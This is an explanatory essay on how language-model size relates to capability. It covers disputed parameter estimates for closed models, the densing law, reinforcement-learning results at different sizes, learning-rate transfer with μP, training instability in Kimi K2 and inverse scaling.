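The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. The number spread quickly online. Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, then reran Li's program and found that the estimate depended heavily on how the program scored the answers.

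In that version, models lost a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could finish a difficult tier with a negative score. According to the paper, negative tier scores were left unchanged, but the program raised them to zero. This made little difference to models above 500 billion parameters, whose average rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Models below a billion parameters guess much more often, and their average rose from about −0.39 to 0.05.

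Small and large models therefore scored closer together than they should have. A rise of 0.1 in the score corresponded to almost five times as many parameters with the compression, but just over twice as many without it. The difference matters most for the leading closed models, because their sizes are estimated by extending the line beyond the open models.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions on researchers used a name that belongs to more than one established researcher. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They didn't trust this number either, and took the sixfold drop as a sign that the method was unreliable for such models.

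Li's revised paper responds to these criticisms. It no longer penalises wrong answers, so the score is the share of questions answered correctly (with half marks for some partial answers), and it leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The range is 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 0.6 to 6.3 trillion for Grok 4.

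Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. At the time of the study, Li had models of only about two known sizes at or above a trillion parameters, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at one trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. Anything larger relies on the line staying straight. A difference of just five points in the score doubles the estimated size, and several things besides size can move a score that far:

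- DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 17.3 points higher when it reasons before answering. On Li's line that would make the same model look about twelve times larger.
- Nvidia's Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, looks like one with 490 billion. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion and looks like 18 billion.
- Claude Opus 4.8 comes out at 236 billion, about a quarter of the estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Li doesn't think the models shrank. The newer ones more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing.

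Li reasonably treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds, but the Nemotron result shows that the estimates can also be far too high. The theoretical minimum, based on how many bits a parameter can hold, is much safer, but calculating it requires the total number of facts a model has stored, which can't be measured with 1,400 questions.

On Li's line, GPT-4's revised score corresponds to about 620 billion parameters and GPT-4o's to about 390 billion. Erdil's figures are 1.8 trillion and 200 billion. Both are within a factor of 3.2 of Li's, so the two methods don't strictly contradict each other. But GPT-4o is roughly an eighth the size of GPT-4 by Erdil's figures and nearly two-thirds by Li's. GPT-4o may have learned more facts per parameter from longer training, or it may have been larger than Erdil thought.

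The newer open models allow a better check, which would cost very little. If the line continues straight, K3 should score about 79 per cent. A much higher or lower score would show that the estimates for the largest closed models need changing.

### Recall at a fixed size has not improved

Li's data also show no clear evidence that newer models remember more than older ones of the same size. He added release date to the fit for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the "densing law", a claim that what a model can do with a given number of parameters doubles every three and a half months, they should have risen by 1.29 points a month.

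This result held when Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the fit on Li's earlier data. They adjusted for the company and the model family, ran the fit with and without the change to negative scores, and left out the models used to sort the questions. The trend stayed close to zero each time. They objected only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts.

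"Not improved" does not rule out slow progress, because the top of Li's 95 per cent interval is 0.33 points a month. At that rate, a model would recall as much as one about 1.8 times its size released a year earlier. That gain would be substantial, but far smaller than the elevenfold gain that doubling every three and a half months implies.

Training methods can also make some difference. The Kimi Team trained an early version of K2 on encyclopaedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 23.8 per cent right after training on the same text ten times, and 28.9 per cent after training once on each of ten differently worded versions. Evidently a model's memory isn't always full, and how a developer presents facts affects how many the model retains. Across the models that companies have released, though, such improvements have not produced a clear trend.

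### Which sizes are now occupied

The table lists the sizes discussed here. Where the active count is "all", the model is dense.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | all | disclosed |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | disclosed |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all | disclosed |
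| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | assumed by Erdil |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | unknown | estimated by Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | unknown | estimated by Erdil |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | unknown | estimated by Li |
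| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | not stated | disclosed |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | disclosed |

Models now exist with total parameter counts from a billion to 2.8 trillion. This is certain because the models are public. On a logarithmic scale, these sizes cover a little over two-thirds of the range between billion-parameter models and hypothetical general AI systems.

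From there to about 15 trillion parameters, the evidence is weak. Some closed models may well be in this range, and Li's central estimates put GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro there. But his range for each extends below K3's size, so his results don't establish that any closed model is larger than the largest open one. There is no good evidence of any model above about 15 trillion parameters. The top of the intermediate range is 36 times the size of K3.

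Measured by active parameters, models have hardly grown since 2022. PaLM still uses more parameters for each token than any other model in the table whose active count is known, and five times as many as K3. People who speculated in 2020 about models larger than GPT-3 mostly imagined dense ones. Developers have since built models that store far more parameters than GPT-3 but, where the active count is public, do less arithmetic per token. A trillion-parameter model from 2026 is therefore only partial evidence about the trillion-parameter models people imagined in 2020.

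## What added size gives that better training does not

Raffel and the advocates of specialist models expect little from added size, because better data and training methods keep making small models more capable. The best-known attempt to measure this improvement is the "densing law", proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). If the law held for everything models do, a developer could get a more capable model by waiting a few months instead of building a larger one.

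### Capability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

They trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for the loss on worked answers to test questions. They then used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from that loss to test scores. Running both steps backwards converts any score into the parameter count of a reference model, assumed to be trained on a trillion tokens, so they didn't have to build a reference model for every score.

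They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks, covering exam questions, difficult reasoning, competition mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3 with 4 billion had reached about 3. The line through the record holders is

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far, t is the time in days and A is about 0.007. This means that the highest density doubles roughly every 3.3 months. (Li uses a slightly slower figure of 3.5 months.) For example, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about four months after its release.

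Small models have improved enormously on these tests, but it is less clear what density measures. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of its increase to more and better training text. LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, but the reference model always gets one trillion, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it for longer.

Under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens should have the same loss as a model with about 80 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, or about 23 billion parameters with Epoch AI's corrected constants. Its density would be between about 3 and 10 without any improvement in method. A model with enough parameters and training text could reach a lower loss than a reference model limited to a trillion tokens could reach at any size, which would make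 its density infinite.

The trend also calls for caution because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, some developers tune their models to popular benchmarks or include test-like material in the training text. Inflated scores especially distort this trend line because it follows only the record holders. The researchers also have an interest in the result, since their team develops the MiniCPM models, as Tsinghua University notes.

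The law can't continue indefinitely at every size either. If it had held from February 2024 to October 2026, a model with about 3 million parameters could now match the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM. Such a model would be smaller than the smallest of the six reference models, most of which did no better than guessing on the benchmarks.

Li accepts the densing law for skills but not for facts. He argues that a model's parameters have to hold specific facts, general procedures such as reasoning, and knowledge of language, and that better training can fit the procedures and language into fewer parameters, but not the facts. This agrees with his finding that recall of facts at a fixed size has not clearly improved.

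### Where small models have caught up

Small models have caught up most clearly on standard tests of exam knowledge, reasoning and programming. According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives examples among models that people can run at home. Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, needs 14 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. It scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. GLM-4.5-Air, which needs four times as much memory at the same precision, scores 23. The much larger GLM-4.6, which needs about 110 gigabytes after heavier compression, scores only 33.

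The best score available on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in two years, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. This rate can't be compared directly with the densing law, which tracks how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given score halves, rather than how quickly an index score doubles.

On a single, well-defined task, a small model can also do better than a much larger one. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips. All three did better than leading commercial models on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and has to meet all of a customer's requirements. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded more than twice as often as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which did not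 have this training and succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

But before practising on their own, the small models learned from 1,198 successful plans written by a much larger DeepSeek model. The training could also make them worse at other tasks. With the reward that worked best for travel, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on general questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent, although it could look up answers in Wikipedia.

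### Training and thinking at a fixed size

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training on problems that DeepSeek used for r1. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two mixture-of-experts models made by the Chinese company Ant Group. The smaller has 104 billion parameters, with 7.4 billion active, and the larger has a trillion, with 63 billion active. Neither model was shown human-written solutions during this training.

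The table gives results from two mathematics competitions for strong school students, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 64 runs.

| Model | Training or answer length | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | first stage of reinforcement learning | 63.5 | 50.3 |
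| 104 billion | imitation of an expert model's solutions | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| 1 trillion | first stage of reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 66.2 |
| 1 trillion | then imitation of its own shortened solutions | 87.3 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion | then a second stage of reinforcement learning | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| 1 trillion | final version, about 2,400 tokens per answer | 64.0 | 52.5 |
| 1 trillion | final version, about 8,100 tokens per answer | 88.1 | 74.1 |
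| 1 trillion | final version, about 20,800 tokens per answer | 91.0 | 78.4 |

After the first stage, the larger model was 15.9 points ahead on HMMT. Further training then raised the larger model's score by 11.9 points. On this test, better training added about three-quarters as much as a tenfold increase in size.

The final version of the larger model can give short, medium or long answers. Thinking longer had diminishing returns on AIME 2025, where going from short to medium answers added 24 points and going from medium to long added only 3.

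When limited to short answers, the trillion-parameter model did about as well as the 104-billion-parameter model had done after its first stage. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the larger model had been through more training and the smaller one could write much longer answers. But it shows that a large model can lose its advantage when its answers must be short. The smaller model has 7.4 billion active parameters and the larger one has 63 billion, so the smaller one can write about 20,000 tokens with the same amount of arithmetic the larger one needs for 2,400.

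Tang and colleagues also studied whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, the question that divided Patel's Believer and Skeptic. They measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that the training first uncovers methods the model had not been using, then makes it use them more consistently. On their account, reinforcement learning can't supply mathematics that was missing from the original training text.

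### Is a trillion parameters a prerequisite?

Tang and colleagues gave both models the same first stage of reinforcement learning and tested them during training. The larger model scored 89.06 per cent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller model had reached only 71.72 per cent after 5,200. The gap is about five of that year's 30 questions. From this comparison they draw a strong conclusion, that "massive parameter capacity is a fundamental prerequisite for effective zero RL", meaning reinforcement learning that starts without human-written solutions.

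The larger model learned more in the experiment, but this doesn't establish that size is a prerequisite, because the smaller model also improved steadily and ended up solving more than two-thirds of the problems. The experiment tested only two sizes from one family, so it can't show whether performance rises gradually or jumps between 104 billion and a trillion parameters.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter model with similar training, scored 77.9 per cent on the same test. This falls between the two results, as we would expect if performance rose gradually with size, although DeepSeek used different data and methods.

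Counting training effort in steps also favors the larger model, which does about 8.5 times as much arithmetic per token. If answers were about the same length, its 3,600 steps took roughly six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The larger model clearly learned more from each problem, but we can't tell from this comparison which model learned more per unit of compute.

The most important evidence against the claim comes from the same study. When the 104-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate solutions from an expert model that had already been through reinforcement learning, it scored 86.2 per cent on AIME 2024, closing more than four-fifths of the gap after the first stage. Tang and colleagues don't state the expert's size, but the improvement suggests that it was the trillion-parameter model. A model of 104 billion parameters can evidently learn most of the skill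 by imitation, though it apparently couldn't develop the skill by itself in this run.

Tang and colleagues also report that the larger model spontaneously began to number its steps and check its answers, while the smaller one needed an extra, hand-designed reward to do so. This looks like a distinct ability of the larger model, but their evidence is mainly selected examples. They also say that the advantage of size grows on harder tests. Their own results don't support this, since both models scored lowest on the February 2026 HMMT, where the gap between them was the smallest of the six tests that both took.

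### Planning trips at three smaller sizes

Wu and colleagues' travel experiment gives a cleaner comparison at the lower end of the intermediate range, because it tests three model sizes and also varies the training. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none for this task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
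| imitation of successful plans | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| reinforcement learning with the same reward | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| best result from any set-up tried | 37.5 | 50.8 | 62.8 |

With the same training, the largest model succeeded almost twice as often as the smallest. But the smallest model did far better after reinforcement learning than the largest did after only imitating examples.

The smallest model did best when trained with an algorithm that explores more widely, while the 7-billion-parameter model did best with a simpler one. Using the best method for each narrowed the gap between them from about 30 points to 25, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from a poor choice of training method for the smaller model.

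The pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates the difference a little, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. The share of individual hard requirements met, such as staying within the budget, rose from 51.4 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 78.7 per cent at 7 billion. That increase is large, though proportionally smaller than the one for complete plans. All three models passed at least 95 per cent of common-sense checks, such as not inventing a hotel, so added size helped mainly with the harder requirements. Wu and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters and make no claims about how larger ones would perform.

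### How larger models come to learn more

A small model may fail to learn a skill from the original data even if it can hold that skill once someone teaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that this happens because common tasks crowd out rare ones.

They start from the scaling laws. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, more text can remove the penalty for limited data but not the penalty for limited size. A billion-parameter model with unlimited text would therefore stop improving at the loss that a model of about 21 billion parameters reaches on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 7 billion with Epoch AI's constants. To get any lower, a developer would have to add parameters. (The exponents that Huang and colleagues quote don't match the published ones, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. It does depend on the formula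 holding for unlimited text, which nobody can check.)

This doesn't tell us which parts of the data the small model fails to learn. To find out, Huang and colleagues built a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once, some of which come up much more often than others. Each task depends on several features, and the network has room for only a limited number in total. They proved that the best possible network keeps the features with the highest utility:

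utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to it

Suppose that one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. In each task, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features will use them all for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. With room for five, it starts to learn the rare task.

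The small network could represent the rare task well if it had nothing else to learn. It doesn't learn the rare task because learning fine details of the common task reduces the average loss more. Tasks that need many features are at a similar disadvantage, since each feature reduces the loss by less. The result resembles Michaud and colleagues' theory, in which models learn the most frequently used skills first, but here the complexity of each task matters too.

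### Why rare lessons don't last in small models

Limited capacity is only part of the explanation. A rare task might appear once in hundreds of steps, so the network has to retain what it learned until the next example. Meanwhile, training on common tasks keeps changing the same parameters, which Huang and colleagues call interference.

In the simple network, training on the common tasks causes changes with a strength of at most 2√(λδ), where λ depends on the most useful feature of the common tasks and δ is the error that remains on them. A larger network can learn the common tasks almost completely, so δ becomes small and the changes become weak. What the network has learned about a rare task then survives until the next example of that task. In a smaller network, δ stays large, and training on the common tasks erases this progress each time.

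They tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then presenting many examples of it at once, keeping the total number the same. After each batch of examples, small networks briefly improved at the task and then lost nearly all of that gain. Larger networks kept some of it and built on it the next time.

The researchers then trained language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text. One was to compare pairs of arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The tasks appeared from about a thousand times per batch to once every ten batches.

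Larger models learned rarer tasks. They also gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the rule rather than memorised the examples. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse, as the theory predicts.

Huang and colleagues also compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain parameters with the direction that would have helped on the comparison task. Without interference, the two directions should be unrelated, with a similarity of zero. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely from batch to batch, and was almost exactly zero in the billion-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues had suggested that useful attention patterns form sooner in larger models because there are more heads in which they can form. Less interference would instead explain why the patterns last in larger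 models once they have formed.

Most of this evidence comes from models below the intermediate range, and only the two largest OLMo models are inside it. In real language models, the researchers tested only two invented tasks, and they varied how often a task appeared but not how complicated it was. They also present their explanation as one of several that probably all contribute. We don't know whether the same mechanism gives a trillion-parameter model an advantage over a 100-billion-parameter one.

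Still, the account fits the Ring-Zero results well. Expert solutions concentrate material that is rare in ordinary text, so a smaller model can learn it by imitating them, without having to remember scattered examples. Huang and colleagues themselves point out that including more examples of a task might be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model.

Training a model on examples of a task works only for tasks the developer has thought of. A company that wants a travel planner can collect travel plans, but nobody can collect examples of every rare skill that users might need. A larger model picks up more of these skills without anyone choosing them. The advantage of size should therefore be greatest on unusual requests, which standard benchmarks mostly don't cover.

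### A reported ceiling on knowledge

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that size makes no difference on some tasks. Marín tested two older model families, Meta's OPT, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 per cent at every size, although the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. On arithmetic, however, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent. Marín concludes that adding parameters beyond 1 or 2 billion does little for "knowledge-intensive" tasks in these families.

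This seems to contradict Li, who found that each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to factual recall. The most likely explanation is that they tested different things. Li asked for facts that a model has to remember, such as when an institution was founded. Marín's questions cover school and college mathematics and abstract algebra, where a model usually has to work out the answer, so calling them tests of knowledge is misleading.

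The format differs too, since MMLU questions have four options. Guessing should score 25 per cent, so scores of 19 or 20 suggest that the models had not learned how to answer such questions. A model that always picked the same letter would score 20 per cent if that letter were right a fifth of the time. These scores are better read as a floor than as a limit on what models of that size can do. In the model series that Wei and colleagues examined, only the larger models scored above chance.

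Marín interprets the falling loss as a sign that models learn to be confidently wrong, but it could simply mean that larger models were slowly learning to reply with a letter. He defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If that answer is a single letter, a model that split its probability equally among the four letters would have a loss of 1.39, which is better than the largest model's 2.1.

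Another part of the paper casts doubt on the flat line itself. In an experiment that swapped attention patterns between two OPT models, the models scored 50 and 43.8 per cent on MMLU before any swapping, more than twice what Marín reports elsewhere. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that he used only 16 questions, too few to establish how well either model does.

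The amount of training data may also matter. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens each, far fewer than recent models of similar size. Du and colleagues found that models begin to improve on MMLU only once their loss is low enough, and a model's loss can stay too high because it has too few parameters or was trained on too little text.

Age alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Li cites an earlier study of BLOOM, a model family from the same period as OPT, in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The simplest way to settle this would be to give Li's questions to the OPT and Pythia models. If their recall rises with size while their MMLU mathematics scores stay flat, the disagreement comes from the difference between the tests.

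Marín ran the experiments in January 2024. He notes that current models are considerably more complex and leaves open whether the pattern holds in other model families. Later results rule out a ceiling on mathematical performance at 1 or 2 billion parameters for models in general.

### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can add total parameters without adding active ones, so it matters which kind produces the gains. Li's results suggest that factual recall depends more on total parameters. Total parameters also seem to matter for text prediction, since adding experts lowered the loss in the Kimi Team's experiments even when the number of active parameters stayed fixed.

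For reasoning, active parameters might matter more, because they determine how much arithmetic a model does for each token. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Steele and Katz asked four models to guess a made-up password by combining facts from different places in a set of invented documents, such as a relative's name and year of birth. Mixtral, which has 47 billion total parameters and about 12 billion active, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. They conclude that Mixtral performed like a model of its active size.

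This evidence is thin because each model had only 15 attempts, and Mixtral guessed just one more password than Llama 3. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, all of them active, guessed only one. When several copies of each model worked together, Llama 3 succeeded 80 per cent of the time and Mixtral 53 per cent. Differences in training mattered at least as much as either parameter count, and Steele and Katz describe their result as suggestive.

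Letting a model think for longer also adds computation, which can partly make up for having few active parameters. But longer thinking can't supply a fact the model never stored, unless the model can work it out or look it up.

It is harder to say whether total or active parameters matter for learning rare skills. Huang and colleagues made their networks wider, which increased both counts together. Adding experts might also reduce interference if common and rare tasks end up using different ones, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. In the Ring-Zero comparison, either count could account for the larger model's higher scores, because it has 9.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller model and 8.5 times as many active ones.

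## Which findings carry over from one size to the next

Few researchers can train a trillion-parameter model, so most of what people know about training large models comes from smaller ones. Some of it carries over because developers have designed the training so that it will. But a problem can first appear in a larger model, and a trend that holds up to one size can reverse at the next.

### Reusing a small model's learning rate

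Before training starts, a developer has to choose many settings. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the training algorithm moves the parameters after each batch of text. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low and may learn almost nothing if it is too high. Nobody can afford to find a good rate by trying several values on a model that costs millions of dollars to train once.

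Copying the best value from a small model usually fails. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a tiny network of n units. Each unit multiplies the input x by one number, U, and then by another, V, and the network adds up the results:

output = x(U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + UₙVₙ)

At the start, the products are positive or negative at random, so they largely cancel out. The first training step adds a small multiple of each U to the matching V, which changes the output by an amount proportional to U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ². Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and the change grows in proportion to n. With the same learning rate, the first step therefore changes the output of an 8,192-unit network 32 times as much as that of a 256-unit network.

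Dividing the learning rate for the Vs by n makes this change the same at every width. Yang and colleagues' scheme, maximal update parametrization or μP, gives the right correction for each part of a real model. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the learning rate for most of the parameters has to fall in proportion as the model gets wider, while the rate for the layer that reads in the tokens stays the same. The developer can then find the best setting on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

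They tuned a model with 40 million parameters this way and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training. But as Lingle (2024) points out in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, the experiment didn't establish that the copied learning rate was the best one, and the new model differed from the GPT-3 one in other ways, such as its numerical precision.

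Lingle therefore measured the best learning rate directly. With ordinary methods, it was 1/64 for the narrowest model and 1/1,024, the lowest value tested, for a model 16 times as wide. At 1/64, the wider model's loss was 7.25 nats instead of 2.74, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,400 tokens instead of 15.

With μP, Lingle compared three learning rates on models with 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters, and the same rate was best for all four. This is impressive across a roughly 4,000-fold range in size, but the rates were spaced a factor of four apart, and at 10 billion parameters the best two were almost tied (losses of 2.167 and 2.169 nats). In a finer search, the best rate shifted slightly as the models got wider.

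Some common design choices broke the transfer, including a standard form of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports that the best learning rate under the original μP also changes with the number of layers. It proposes a modified version that kept the best rate stable from 2 layers to 128, a range that includes the 126 layers of the largest Llama 3 model.

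Researchers also disagree about why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, and that weight decay keeps wide and narrow models training similarly after that. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also finds that the assumptions fail, but still measures good transfer. The theory evidently doesn't fully explain why μP works, which is a reason to be careful about using μP far beyond the sizes where people have tested it.

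### A test on a 155-billion-parameter model

The largest open models are mixtures of experts, which developers often enlarge by adding experts as well as width. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that learning rates still transfer when such models get wider, though the best value shifts slightly upward. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the approach to train a model with 155 billion total and 17 billion active parameters for the Korean company Kakao.

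The best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts. They planned to use 10 trillion tokens, which is too many even for test runs on a small model. So they trained a model a quarter as wide, with 10.8 billion total parameters, five times at different learning rates, for about 500 billion tokens each time. The best rate fell steadily as training went on, and they extrapolated this trend to 20 times as many tokens to get a rate of 0.000385 for the full run.

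By the 6ND rule, the full run took about 20 times as much compute as the five test runs together, so choosing the learning rate added about 5 per cent to the cost. (Kim and colleagues say 98 times, but that figure fits a comparison with a single test run much better.)

The loss didn't jump suddenly during training, which shows that the learning rate wasn't far too high. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether it was the best one would have required several full-sized runs, which they couldn't afford. The usual evidence for transfer at large sizes is similar, in that a developer uses the predicted setting once and it works well enough.

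A developer choosing a learning rate can therefore skip many of the sizes in between. This helps anyone who wants to go straight to a very large model, but it doesn't help them predict what the model will be able to do.

### Runaway attention scores in Kimi K2

A run can also become unstable for reasons other than a badly chosen learning rate. For its trillion-parameter model, the Kimi Team wanted to use Muon, a newer training algorithm that reaches a lower loss than AdamW, a variant of Adam, from the same amount of text. *Kimi K2* reports that when the team tried Muon on a test model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, the largest attention scores quickly rose above 1,000.

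An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in proportion to the exponentials of these scores. A token that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times as much attention. If scores differ by hundreds, the head attends to only one token, and a small change in the parameters can make it switch abruptly to a different one. The team says that scores above 1,000 usually make training unstable. The loss can jump, and occasionally the run fails.

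The team's solution, QK-Clip, uses the fact that each score is the product of two sets of numbers, called the query and the key. After every training step, the program checks the largest score in each head and, if it is above 100, shrinks the parameters that produce that head's queries and keys. For a head with a top score of 400, it would halve both sets of parameters, which cuts the score to a quarter, or 100. Only a few heads had runaway scores, so most of the model was unaffected.

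In the full K2 run, the highest attention scores soon reached the limit of 100. After about 30 per cent of the training steps, they had settled at lower values without further intervention. The loss never spiked over 15.5 trillion tokens of training.

The team presents runaway scores as a problem of scaling Muon up to larger models. The scores appeared in the test run at 53 billion parameters, but that run doesn't show at what size the problem begins. The algorithm also matters, since the team saw runaway scores less often with AdamW. A developer who went from small models trained with AdamW to larger ones trained with Muon could easily blame the wrong change.

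Still, this is probably the clearest practical case for training an intermediate model. The test model had about a twentieth of K2's total parameters, and it exposed a fault that could have ruined a much more expensive run. Before the full run, the team also checked that QK-Clip did not worsen a model's performance.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A trend that looks reliable can also mislead researchers. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People who checked a sample agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time, so these were not trick questions.

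In Memo Trap, one of the winners, a model has to change the last word of a famous saying. For example, it is told to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" because they had memorized the saying better.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. Larger models may rely too much on memorised text, or they may imitate human mistakes more faithfully. They may do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if it didn't contain the word "not". Or they may be misled by the examples in the prompt. Training models to follow instructions didn't always help. On a task that involves copying sentences with their spelling mistakes intact, it made performance fall more steeply with size in two series of models.

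The original results came from models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests on versions of PaLM with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest version had about four and a half times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout.

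McKenzie and colleagues later obtained results from GPT-4 on some of the tasks. Four of them show how varied the outcomes were.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, 1 to 540 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | end a famous saying with a different word | fell, with a slight rise at the end | below chance, and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | recognise a valid logical argument | fell, then partly recovered | almost perfect |
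| Into the Unknown | choose the fact that would help answer a question | kept falling | did well |
| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern when told to | kept falling | got some right |

Results up to PaLM suggested that larger models are worse at Into the Unknown. GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about eight times as much compute to train as PaLM, did well on it. Its training differed in other ways too, so size may not fully explain the improvement. The same caveat applies to the earlier example of Hindsight Neglect, on which GPT-4 also reversed a decline.

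Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the misleading one and get the answer wrong, while large models do the intended one. Wu and Lo's question about heat flow fits this description. If the explanation is right, some medium-sized models differ from both smaller and larger ones in being confidently wrong on these tasks.

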